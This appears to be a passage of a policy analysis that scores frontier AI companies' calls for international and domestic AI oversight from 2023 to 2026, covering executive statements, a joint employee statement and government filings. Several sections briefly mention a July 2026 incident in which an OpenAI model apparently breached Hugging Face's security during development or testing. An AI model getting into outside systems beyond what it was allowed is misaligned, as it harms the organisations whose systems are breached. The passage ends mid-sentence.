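In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world should start with something like the IPCC. It should then add an international centre for safety research modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA that would audit AI systems, he said. The first proposal is level 1 and the last is level 3, because he mentioned auditing as well as an agency. "Perhaps one day" weakens the last proposal considerably, but no more than "eventually" does in OpenAI's essay. Hassabis's 2026 remark that Google DeepMind could not slow down alone has no level because he did not ask for an institution.

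In a June 2023 post for European readers, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a multilateral framework modeled on ICAO. An AI system that one country had certified as safe would also count as safe in others, as aircraft already do. The proposal is level 2, and it concerns market access as much as safety, because a company that sells the same software in a hundred countries saves a great deal if it has to pass only one test.

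Meta's best-known voices were sceptical. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research was counterproductive and that rivals were using safety as a cover for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued in a July 2024 essay for releasing models openly. He rejected closing American models to keep them from China, and wanted leading companies to work closely with the US government and its allies to preserve those countries' advantage. Both statements are level 0. Neither counts as opposition to international oversight, because LeCun objected to any regulation of research, whether national or international, and Zuckerberg was writing about access to models.

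Musk has asked for more drastic action than any of the other executives, but not for much international governance. Several months before he announced xAI, he signed a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, according to Gizmodo. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop voluntarily. A moratorium is level 4, but the letter proposed no joint arrangement among those governments, so the entry is level 0 with an upper limit of 4. At Bletchley Park that November, Musk wanted an independent referee who could watch the leading companies and raise the alarm. Outside checking is level 3, but Musk did not say which governments, if any, would appoint the referee, so this entry is level 0 with an upper limit of 3.

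### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and notes that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet.

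The senior signers came from four of the six companies:

- Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic
- Pachocki of OpenAI
- Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist
- Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment

Microsoft employees signed too, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them (267) anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that by 2 August the total was 1,324 and the names included Sutskever, who had since left OpenAI and was now at Safe Superintelligence.

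A joint effort to develop tools is closest to level 1, with an upper limit of 4 because governments could later use the tools to enforce a slowdown. That is a low score for a statement that drew so much attention, but such a modest request probably helps explain why so many people could sign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted only the ability to pause, not a pause itself. The signers also signed as individuals, so a chief scientist's signature does not mean that the company endorses the effort. Of the senior signers, only Amodei runs one of the six companies.

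### From an agency to compatible standards

The institutions OpenAI asks for have become weaker. In May 2023 it proposed an international agency with authority over developers everywhere and the power to restrict what they could deploy. In July 2026 it proposed a forum under American leadership, and the penalty for breaking the rules appeared to be losing access to the technology. In September Lehane wrote of "compatible" approaches that each country could put into its own law, and Altman proposed common standards to the Security Council.

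Over the same period, executives became much more willing to talk about slowing down. Altman dismissed a six-month pause in 2023, but by July 2026 he was saying that OpenAI might have to pace its work. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Although the aim has become more ambitious, OpenAI now proposes more limited means of achieving it. This may be partly because the US government now rejects global governance of AI, which would make a US-led forum easier to request than an international inspectorate.

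The change has not been a steady decline. Altman was still talking about the IAEA in February 2026, and Favaro and Clark's verified pause, from a month before Altman's article, is much stronger than the forum. Audience also matters. The 2023 essay was a general discussion of a technology that did not yet exist, while the Security Council remarks listed things that governments with little trust in one another might do soon.

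### Share offerings and new models

Both companies made their June appeals while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially for an offering days before it published Favaro and Clark's paper, and soon after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. OpenAI filed at the same time as Altman and Pachocki's memo, though Semafor notes that the company had not decided when to sell.

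Critics drew different conclusions from the timing. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic was hyping its capabilities to investors. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research suspected that the company might want to freeze the market while it was ahead. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all and predicted that "Elon Musk would never slow down". In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a centre at Fudan University also remarked on how close together the filing and the appeal were.

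These motives are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic is exaggerating its technology to attract money, calling for a pause is a strange way to do it, since a pause would delay the products investors are paying for. If it wants to preserve its lead, it must expect the pause to happen, which Giansiracusa thinks is impossible. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's leaders asked for an international agency three years before the company filed for an offering, and the September appeals followed the Hugging Face attack as well as the filings.

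More damaging is that Anthropic loosened its own rules four months before it asked for collective restraint. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". His reasoning is at least consistent with Favaro and Clark's view of a pause by one company. In September, Altman took a position similar to the commitment Anthropic had dropped, telling the Security Council that companies should not train models without a strong safety case.

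ABC News pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had each released new models in the week before the Security Council meeting, after calling for the frontier to be paced. Altman responded to this kind of criticism in general terms, telling the Council that competition was no excuse for rash decisions and that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before. Amodei promised to slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. Under his definition, a new release is consistent with pacing if the company has tested the model properly. Almost any release schedule would fit that definition unless outsiders can check the testing, so the embedded evaluators are an especially important part of the plan.

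Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions about how a brake would work or whether it had overstated its systems' abilities. It rejects the charge by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, that it pursues a "regulatory capture agenda". In his September essay, Amodei describes such accusations as a consequence of the company's support for regulation. The programmer Robert O'Callahan, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", answered more bluntly in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that every signer he knew was sincere. He may well be right about them, but the sincerity of 1,300 employees is poor evidence of what their employers will ask for in a filing.

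The table lists the strongest and the latest of these requests for each company. The Microsoft and xAI entries date from 2023 and are based on one or two statements each, so they are weak evidence of what those companies' leaders want now. "Up to" marks the strongest reading where the wording allows more than one.

| Company | Strongest request | Level | Latest request | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
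| OpenAI | Agency to inspect developers and restrict deployment (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, May 2023) | 4 | Common testing standards that let countries verify compliance (Altman, September 2026) | 2, up to 3 |
| Anthropic | Option of a verified slowdown or pause across several countries (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) | 3, up to 4 | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI-made biological weapons (Amodei, September 2026) | 2, up to 4 |
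| Google | Body to audit AI systems, perhaps one day (Hassabis, October 2023) | 3 | International effort to build tools for pacing (Dragan, July 2026) | 1, up to 4 |
| Microsoft | Mutual recognition of safety certificates (Smith, June 2023) | 2 | The same | 2 |
| Meta | International effort to build tools for pacing (Zhao, July 2026) | 1, up to 4 | The same | 1, up to 4 |
| xAI | Six-month pause, by government moratorium if necessary (Musk, March 2023) | 0, up to 4 | Independent referee for leading companies (Musk, November 2023) | 0, up to 3 |

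## Responses to US government consultations, 2023 and 2025

The same companies have advised the US government on AI under both Biden and Trump. In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for ideas for the AI Action Plan. Neither request could lead directly to enforceable duties.

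OpenAI changed its advice the most. In 2023 it supported licences for its own future models, but in 2025 it offered the government a voluntary partnership and asked for protection from state laws. Its international requests also shifted from safety to security and trade.

### Licensing in 2023

NTIA asked about tests before and after release, certification, and "regulatory requirements such as audits or licensing". It received more than 1,440 comments, but only about 175 came from organisations or people writing in an institutional role.

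OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models" (general-purpose models that many products can build on). Under such a system, developers might have to disclose large training runs to the government and might need a licence to create a model likely to surpass those already shown to be safe. Licence holders could have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. OpenAI added that licensing the companies that supply computing power could help with enforcement.

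Anthropic's proposals would have worked much like licensing, though the company did not ask for licences by name. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), it proposed that developers confidentially register each large training run with their home country's government before it began, giving details such as the model's size and the safety plan. It suggested a provisional cut-off of 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training. Before release, models would have to undergo external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find flaws. If a model exceeded a set risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

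Anthropic also suggested that the government explore a registry of advanced chips, remote or on-site monitoring, and enforcement against developers who broke the rules. A verified international pause would need much the same tools, but in 2023 Anthropic proposed them for a single government.

Google recommended that existing agencies share oversight of AI, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with no regulatory powers, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*. OpenAI's Altman, by contrast, had just asked the Senate for a new licensing agency, and Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* described the companies' advice to NTIA as conflicting. *Lab Statements on AI Governance* found public support for licensing or registration from OpenAI and Anthropic but not from Google.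 The search took nine hours of work, and its failure to find support from Google is not evidence that Google was opposed.

Microsoft also wrote to NTIA, as Search Engine Journal reported, and it supported licensing in two other documents that year. In July, Microsoft (2023) committed to supporting a licensing regime for the "secure development and deployment" of highly capable models. It went further in a document for the Bletchley Park summit, where it supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime". AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the text to 26 October.

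### International requests in 2023

A globally coordinated licence scores level 2 with an upper limit of 4, the same as the global licensing that Altman suggested to the Senate. Coordination might mean only that countries use similar criteria, but a licence is binding wherever a government issues it. Microsoft wrote the document for the British hosts of an international summit, so it shows little about what the company would ask of the US government.

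OpenAI told NTIA that it strongly supported efforts to "harmonize the emergent accountability expectations for AI", giving as examples NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for American and European officials. This statement scores level 2 on safety. The company also noted that policymakers were considering international agreements, among many other measures, and offered to help, but this statement is too general to score.

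Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's founders had published their level 4 proposal for an international agency that could inspect developers and restrict deployment. The NTIA comment included several of the same measures, such as licences for the most capable models and the use of computing power to decide whom the rules should cover, but it omitted the agency. Wei and colleagues credited OpenAI with supporting an "IAEA" for AI, but they based this on the founders' essay.

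This omission does not meet the first condition for treating silence as meaningful, because NTIA asked mainly what American policy should require. OpenAI could also reasonably answer that the proposed agency was for superintelligence, which was not NTIA's subject. Even so, the gap between the filing and the leaders' statements is large, and it appeared while the White House was interested in regulating AI, so Trump's hostility to global governance cannot be the only reason OpenAI's filings ask for less than its leaders do.

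Anthropic made the most specific international requests. It wanted the United States to work with the European Union, the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and other partners to harmonise safety standards. It also asked for certifications valid across borders, and for collaboration among international bodies on "high, interoperable standards" for security and oversight. These requests are all level 2. The motive was partly commercial, since Anthropic warned that competing national certificates would act as barriers to trade. It complained that early drafts of the EU's AI Act would have required companies to train systems for the European market on European data alone.

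Google DeepMind's comment to NTIA supported coordination among governments on standards, according to Wei and colleagues, so it belongs at level 2 as well.

The public statements and formal submissions here were made unusually close together, and companies did not consistently ask for more in one than in the other. OpenAI asked for less in its filing than its founders did in their essay, but Anthropic asked for more in its filing than Amodei did a month later in his Senate testimony, which stayed at level 0. Microsoft's president proposed in June that countries recognise one another's safety certificates, which is level 2 at most, while the company's October document could be read as high as level 4. Anthropic and Microsoft therefore do not fit a pattern in which companies simply promote international oversight in public and then leave it out of their formal submissions.

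### Rules for American developers in 2025

When the companies wrote to OSTP in March 2025, they repeated its language. Anthropic "strongly" supported the effort to strengthen American dominance, and Google welcomed the same goal. Because OSTP had mentioned dominance in its request for submissions, these phrases are weak evidence of what the companies wanted, and what they asked OSTP to do is more informative.

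OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". They would keep officials informed about risks and capabilities, and in return would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from liability. That protection would include preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and named SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, as an example of the legislation it wanted to preempt. It acknowledged that only Congress could preempt state laws. The proposal did not include licences for developers, which OpenAI had supported less than two years earlier.

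Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models and for voluntary government tests in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). It complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Google's position had changed less than OpenAI's, because in 2023 it had already preferred existing agencies to a new regulator.

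Anthropic (2025), which did not ask for preemption, wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) and build up its capacity to test any powerful model for national security dangers. As evidence, it cited its own tests, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, had become better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development. It also found that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the person asking was clearly malicious.

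Anthropic's domestic requests were nevertheless milder in 2025 than in 2023. It wanted compulsory testing only if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, and it thought the government first needed the means to gather and judge that evidence. It no longer asked for a registry of training runs. Part of this caution dated from 2023, when Anthropic had written that good outside testers should exist before red teaming became compulsory.

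### Export controls and allies

Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about other countries in 2025 concerned the AI diffusion rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had published in January. The rule sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips.

OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but put more countries in the top one:

- Tier I would hold American allies and other countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and were unlikely to let chips leak. Limits on how much computing power each country could buy would go.
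- Tier II would hold only countries with a history of letting controlled chips reach Tier III. They could move up by improving their security.
- Tier III would hold China and a small group of countries aligned with it, with no access to American systems.

OpenAI justified this partly by market share, defining the total market as the whole world except China and its few allies. The US government would write the principles, and other countries would have to accept them without having any say in them, so the tiers alone are level 0.

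Three other requests do involve several states. OpenAI hoped that Tier I governments would coordinate their controls on cybersecurity and on access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it). Its Compact for AI would combine common security standards with easier access to capital and supply chains for allies, and it could grow into a network to compete with China's infrastructure alliances. Both requests are level 2. The third request was for coordinated bans on Huawei chips and other Chinese infrastructure. A ban is binding in any country that adopts it, so OpenAI's filing has an upper limit of 4.

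That score of 4 has little in common with the 4 that OpenAI's founders earned in May 2023. The founders wanted an agency with authority over every leading developer, including OpenAI. The bans would apply to Chinese suppliers and would probably help OpenAI sell more. OpenAI asked for quite a lot of international coordination on security but none on safety.

OpenAI's attitude to Europe also changed. In 2023 it named a US-EU forum as a place to harmonise expectations. In 2025 it warned that American states were passing laws modelled on the EU's AI regulation, and that these laws helped China because they were easier to enforce against American companies. It also criticised the EU for letting copyright holders opt out of AI training, and Britain for considering a similar rule. These criticisms do not amount to opposition to international oversight.

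Anthropic asked the administration to tighten export controls by restricting the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China, and to spend more on enforcement. It also wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without a review. The limit was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit it.

Its main international proposal was for agreements between governments. A country at high risk of chip smuggling would have to sign one before it could host a data centre with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The country would promise to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

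Such an agreement could be scored as level 4, because it would bind two governments and the second would have to enforce the terms. But a coder could also treat it like an ordinary export control and give it 0, because the United States would dictate those terms and the other country would gain no say over how anyone develops AI. Anthropic also asked for frontier companies and intelligence agencies, including those of the Five Eyes, to monitor adversaries' capabilities together, which counts as level 1. The filing as a whole therefore gets level 1 with an upper limit of 4, entirely for security proposals.

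Google argued that the existing rule already went too far, placing "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, and promised a fuller analysis by May. The three positions fit the companies' businesses fairly well, since Google rents out computing power around the world and OpenAI was looking for customers in as many countries as possible. Anthropic's support for export controls is harder to explain as tailored to a government audience, because Amodei made the same request in his public essay of January 2026.

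### Testing by a company's home government

Google made the most developed proposal of the three for international safety standards. Under its plan, an American company whose model might help someone make a chemical weapon, for example, would work with US officials on a narrow set of scientific tests. Countries with a reciprocity arrangement would accept the results and let the company sell the model without further government tests. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". It also asked the United States to work with "aligned countries" on standards for advanced models and on shared risk thresholds, meaning agreement about which capabilities are too dangerous to release without safeguards.

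Common standards are level 2, with an upper limit of 3 because a government that tests models against a shared threshold is checking compliance on behalf of other governments. Microsoft's 2023 idea of mutual recognition was similar but did not include shared thresholds.

The plan could improve safety or weaken it. Few governments have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model really helps with weapons, so it would be wasteful for thirty countries to run poor versions of the same test. On the other hand, most of the leading models are American, which means that Washington would do most of the testing and other governments would have to trust it. They would lose a chance to catch what the first test missed. Much would depend on how good the American tests were, and Google wanted those to be voluntary. (Google also left open which government would be home for Gemini, a model that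 it develops largely in London.)

Google wanted standards "based on American values" partly to keep foreign governments from requiring duplicate tests before a product could go on sale. It recommended existing international standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. It also asked the US to promote frameworks that reflected American values at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

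Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". This principle could allow an international body that only audited finished systems, like the one Hassabis had thought the world might need one day, but not one that could stop a training run. It also asked the US government to oppose compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help adversaries, and criticised "overly broad" requirements of this kind in the EU. Because the AI Act is international oversight on a regional scale, Google was explicitly opposing one part of an international regime. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic went that far in its response to OSTP.

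### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that develops safety practices with its member companies' support. In March 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it included every company in this comparison except xAI. The day after OpenAI and Google filed, it sent OSTP a short response with a section on international coordination.

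In its *FMF Response* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked the United States to lead in setting international AI standards, which it thought would bring countries' security and governance practices closer together (level 2). It also asked the United States to strengthen coordination with foreign bodies that evaluate advanced AI, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (level 1). It argued that this coordination would be "essential" for deploying American models securely abroad and could help researchers find gaps in the evidence. Both requests concern safety as well as security.

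The Forum, to which OpenAI and Anthropic belonged, made an international safety request that neither company made in its own filing. The two companies may have been content to leave the subject to the Forum, but an association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member wants.

The Forum also framed its request in terms the administration could accept. It cited a 2019 order from Trump's first term as a precedent for American leadership on standards, and it spoke of "democratic values". Google had likewise presented common standards as a way to help American exporters. Evidently, a company could propose modest international cooperation on safety to this White House, as long as the United States led it.

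### The Harvard study, Microsoft and Meta

There are 10,068 responses, so most people will know them through summaries. *The People Have Spoken*, written at Harvard by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), is the most ambitious summary. They read 45 responses closely, 16 of them from large technology companies, and used a language model to classify the full set.

To check the method, the researchers compared the answers of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their answers matched about 99% of the time on the type of organisation behind a response and about 85% of the time on its worldview. The researchers chose Gemini for the full run because it was cheaper, and refined its instructions to reduce errors. Gemini discarded 485 responses as unserious, vague or off-topic, and gave each of the remaining 9,583 up to two of six labels. Accelerationists want fast development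 with little regulation, and Open AI Innovators want models and data to be freely available. Responsible AI Advocates stress fairness and transparency, while Safety Advocates worry most about catastrophic risks. The Public Interest AI label covers concern for civil liberties and equal access, and National Security Hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

Carvão and colleagues found that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from industry's responses, with Anthropic a notable exception. They described OpenAI and Meta as accelerationists. The filings mostly support this account, although Google also made a safety proposal, for shared risk thresholds. The 85% agreement figure deserves some caution because it isn't adjusted for chance agreement, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

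The bigger problem is that the study has no label for international oversight. The model was instructed to classify a comment as National Security Hawk if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. OpenAI's proposal for an alliance on data centre security would fit that label, and so might a proposal for an alliance on safety. A call for a treaty could be classified as Safety Advocate or Public Interest AI. The study therefore cannot show how many of the 10,068 respondents wanted international oversight, but its data are public, so another team could repeat the classification with a label for it.

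The study misquotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Anthropic wrote that a theft could "significantly harm" the regime. The error is small, but it makes Anthropic sound more alarmed than it was.

Carvão and colleagues report that Microsoft asked for proper funding for NIST and wider use of American models by defence and intelligence agencies, and that it supported voluntary, risk-based rules for each sector. Their summary does not mention the licensing regime Microsoft had supported in 2023, or any international request, but Microsoft's response may have included either.

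Meta's priority was open models, which it called the foundation of American leadership. According to Carvão and colleagues, Meta asked for federal preemption of state laws and opposed export controls on the weights of open models, arguing that these would only weaken American interests. It also wanted the government to help export open models so that American technical standards would spread. This is level 0, since one country would set the standards and others would adopt them by using the models. In an earlier NTIA consultation on open models, Meta (2024) similarly recommended support for responsible open source AI "domestically and in international fora". Zuckerberg made much the same case to the public in his July 2024 essay on openness.

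It is unclear whether xAI responded to OSTP. It is not among the 16 large companies in the Harvard study, but the study puts responses from all other technology companies in a second group of 249, which could include one from xAI. The Frontier Model Forum did not speak for xAI either. No response from xAI would be expected in 2023, because Musk announced the company a month after NTIA's deadline.

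### Who was silent in 2025

OSTP listed "international collaboration" as a possible topic, which in principle invited respondents to discuss international oversight. Respondents did take up suggested topics. The Open Source Initiative, which defends the definition of open source software, noted, for example, that open source development was on the list and wrote about that. But OSTP did little to encourage discussion of international oversight. Its request was mainly about how to remove barriers to American leadership, as Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) summarised it, and companies could tell which answers would be welcome.

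Anthropic's silence on international safety, like OpenAI's, counts as evidence. Anthropic wrote about the Five Eyes and agreements with foreign governments, so it was not confining itself to domestic policy. It mentioned testing Claude with both the British and American safety institutes, but asked the government only to preserve the American one. It used only 10 of its 15 pages, so it had room for the sentence needed to repeat its 2023 recommendation of common safety standards with some of the same allies.

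This does not show that Anthropic opposed such standards. Amodei later explained why the company's early requests were so modest, and his account suggests that it chose requests it thought would succeed. If so, it may have underestimated the chances of modest requests, since Google asked for shared risk thresholds a week later. However, Google's proposal also included benefits for American exporters, which may have made it easier to submit.

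The table compares the two years. The levels apply only to international requests, and "up to" again marks the strongest reading.

| Company | Rules for developers, 2023 | International request, 2023 | Rules for developers, 2025 | International request, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable future models | Harmonised accountability rules: level 2, safety | Voluntary partnership; preemption of state laws | Common security standards and bans on Chinese equipment: level 2, up to 4, security |
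| Anthropic | Registration of large training runs; compulsory red teaming | Safety standards shared with the EU and Five Eyes: level 2, safety | Government testing, compulsory if evidence shows critical risks | Shared intelligence and agreements against chip smuggling: level 1, up to 4, security |
| Google | Oversight by existing agencies | Coordination on standards: level 2, safety | Voluntary tests; preemption of state laws | Shared risk thresholds and mutual acceptance of tests: level 2, up to 3, safety and market access |
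| Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models | Globally coordinated licensing, in a document for the UK summit: level 2, up to 4, safety | Voluntary, risk-based rules for each sector | Not scored |
| Meta | Support for open models (2024) | Support for open source in international forums (2024): level 0 | Preemption of state laws; no export controls on open models | Exports that spread American standards: level 0, market access |
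| xAI | Not yet announced | None | Unclear whether it responded | Not scored |

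## The companies' 2026 proposals for US law

In its blueprint for a federal framework, dated 2 June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory testing, annual audits and penalties for violations. In its March 2025 filing, it had offered the federal government a voluntary partnership. The blueprint is a policy paper, so OpenAI chose its subject and length, and no official had told the company beforehand that the purpose was American dominance. The blueprint is therefore a better guide to what OpenAI wants from lawmakers than the 2025 filing, though it does not bind the company.

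### OpenAI's blueprint

Most of the blueprint concerns American law. OpenAI wants Congress to build on frontier-safety measures from three states: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It calls this "reverse federalism", because the states work out common rules before Congress adopts them nationwide. Large developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, protect unreleased model weights, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors" in liability law. In 2025 it had wanted protection from liability in return for cooperating voluntarily.

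Developers' biggest new duty would be to submit their most capable models to CAISI for government evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes, but OpenAI specifies that its role should not be "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded and decide whether to release the model. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

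*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, notes that it is unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI wants companies to "implement appropriate safeguards" and to face consequences if they fail, so a reckless release might still be illegal, but a regulator would have to prove that after the model was already in use. There is a good reason for the deadline, since an understaffed agency could otherwise delay a product for months. But the deadline also means that Congress could make the requirement ineffective by underfunding CAISI.

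Events later in June showed why a developer might want both provisions. The executive order of 2 June had set up nominally voluntary testing. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that this became a licensing regime in practice when the administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, and had OpenAI limit GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies. Nobody outside the government, and perhaps nobody inside it, knew what a company had to do to get approval. OpenAI's blueprint predates these restrictions, so its rule against blocking was not a response to them. Still, a law that made CAISI's role advisory and gave it a deadline would offer some protection against a repeat.

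OpenAI again asked for preemption, but only with a comprehensive federal framework in place, and only of state laws that address the same frontier-safety risks. States would keep their powers over matters such as child safety, electricity and education. This is a fairer exchange than the 2025 proposal, in which states would have lost their laws and the public would have got a voluntary partnership. But if preemption took effect when Congress passed the law, states would lose their powers over frontier safety at once, while compulsory evaluations would wait until CAISI was ready to carry them out.

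In the blueprint, OpenAI also requests stronger export controls on chips, which it describes as a safety strategy as well as an economic one. Other states would have no say in those controls.

### The blueprint's international provisions

Most of what OpenAI writes about other governments is in one paragraph near the end. It wants democratic nations to have compatible safety frameworks and channels for sharing information, respond together to serious incidents, and agree on ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI argues that without shared measurements, developers may race harder and governments will struggle to tell when more safeguards are needed. The existing network of AI safety institutes would help develop the measurement methods and might later help check compliance.

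| Provision | Level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory CAISI evaluation, with no power to block release | 0 | One government runs it |
| Release without penalty if the evaluation is late | 0 | It concerns only CAISI and the developer |
| Preemption of state frontier-safety laws | 0 | It moves authority within one country |
| Stronger export controls | 0 | Other states have no say |
| Audit standards that work "across jurisdictions" | 0, up to 2 | The jurisdictions could be American states or countries |
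| Joint incident response and measurement of self-improvement | 1, up to 2 | Shared measurements could become a common standard |
| Compatible safety frameworks | 2 | Each country keeps its own law |
| Network of safety institutes | 2, up to 3 | It might in time help check compliance |

Six days after the date on the blueprint, Altman and Pachocki asked for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development. The blueprint already includes two parts of that request, shared safety standards in the form of compatible frameworks, and coordination, though by existing national institutes. It treats slowing down only as a question for governments. CAISI would give policymakers the information they need to decide on the pace of development, which OpenAI thinks no single company should control.

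The international organisation itself is missing, although OpenAI had already been discussing one. In mid-May it backed a global body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) introduces the idea with the words "Looking to the future" and writes that policymakers "should begin considering more ambitious ideas", including "international governance bodies that facilitate coordination" on risks, safeguards and security incidents. This is level 1, with an upper limit of 2.

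So the memo did not contradict the company's policy staff, who had the same idea on a list for later. OpenAI may have left it out of the blueprint because Congress cannot create an international organisation by itself. But Congress can fund American participation in one or tell the administration to seek one, and OpenAI asked for neither.

### From July to September

On 15 July, two weeks after Altman proposed a US-led forum in the Financial Times, OpenAI's policy chief connected that proposal to the bills in Congress. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that national legislation is "critical for a US-led international framework". He quoted Altman's description of the forum, so the proposal appeared almost unchanged, still at level 2, in a text aimed at American lawmakers. Lehane added a sequence in which the states align their laws, Congress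 turns them into a national standard, and the United States builds a global framework on that standard.

He warned the states against "policy creep" and argued that they should not have to manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews.

On 8 September, Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down. By the next day, Lehane was asking states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted. He repeated the call for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. Euronews called this a U-turn in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). It certainly was one compared with March 2025, but not compared with June, because the blueprint already included compulsory evaluations and enforceable penalties. OpenAI's attitude to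 state legislation had changed more clearly since the summer. Lehane did not mention preemption in the September post, although he recommended the blueprint that contains it.

OpenAI gave up less by endorsing the four bills than it might seem. All four had already passed the legislature and needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. By Lehane's description, only SB 1119 would place duties on companies that run chatbots, and it deals with the safety of children and teenagers. AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, AB 1864 would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards, and SB 813 would create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks. As Lehane describes them, none of the bills would limit how OpenAI develops its frontier models, and all four are level 0. They may still be good laws, and auditors with proper credentials would be useful to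 any later international scheme.

In the same post, Lehane also made a request that would have burdened the company more. He wanted a legal duty to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model breaches during development or testing, if the model then gets into protected systems or data. That duty would probably have covered OpenAI's own attack on Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI's June blueprint would probably have missed because it proposed compulsory reports only for incidents involving models already deployed.

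The fullest of OpenAI's international proposals that year was OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which it published on 21 September, two days before Altman addressed the Security Council. The company asked the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for frontier models, working through CAISI and the network of safety institutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects for them:

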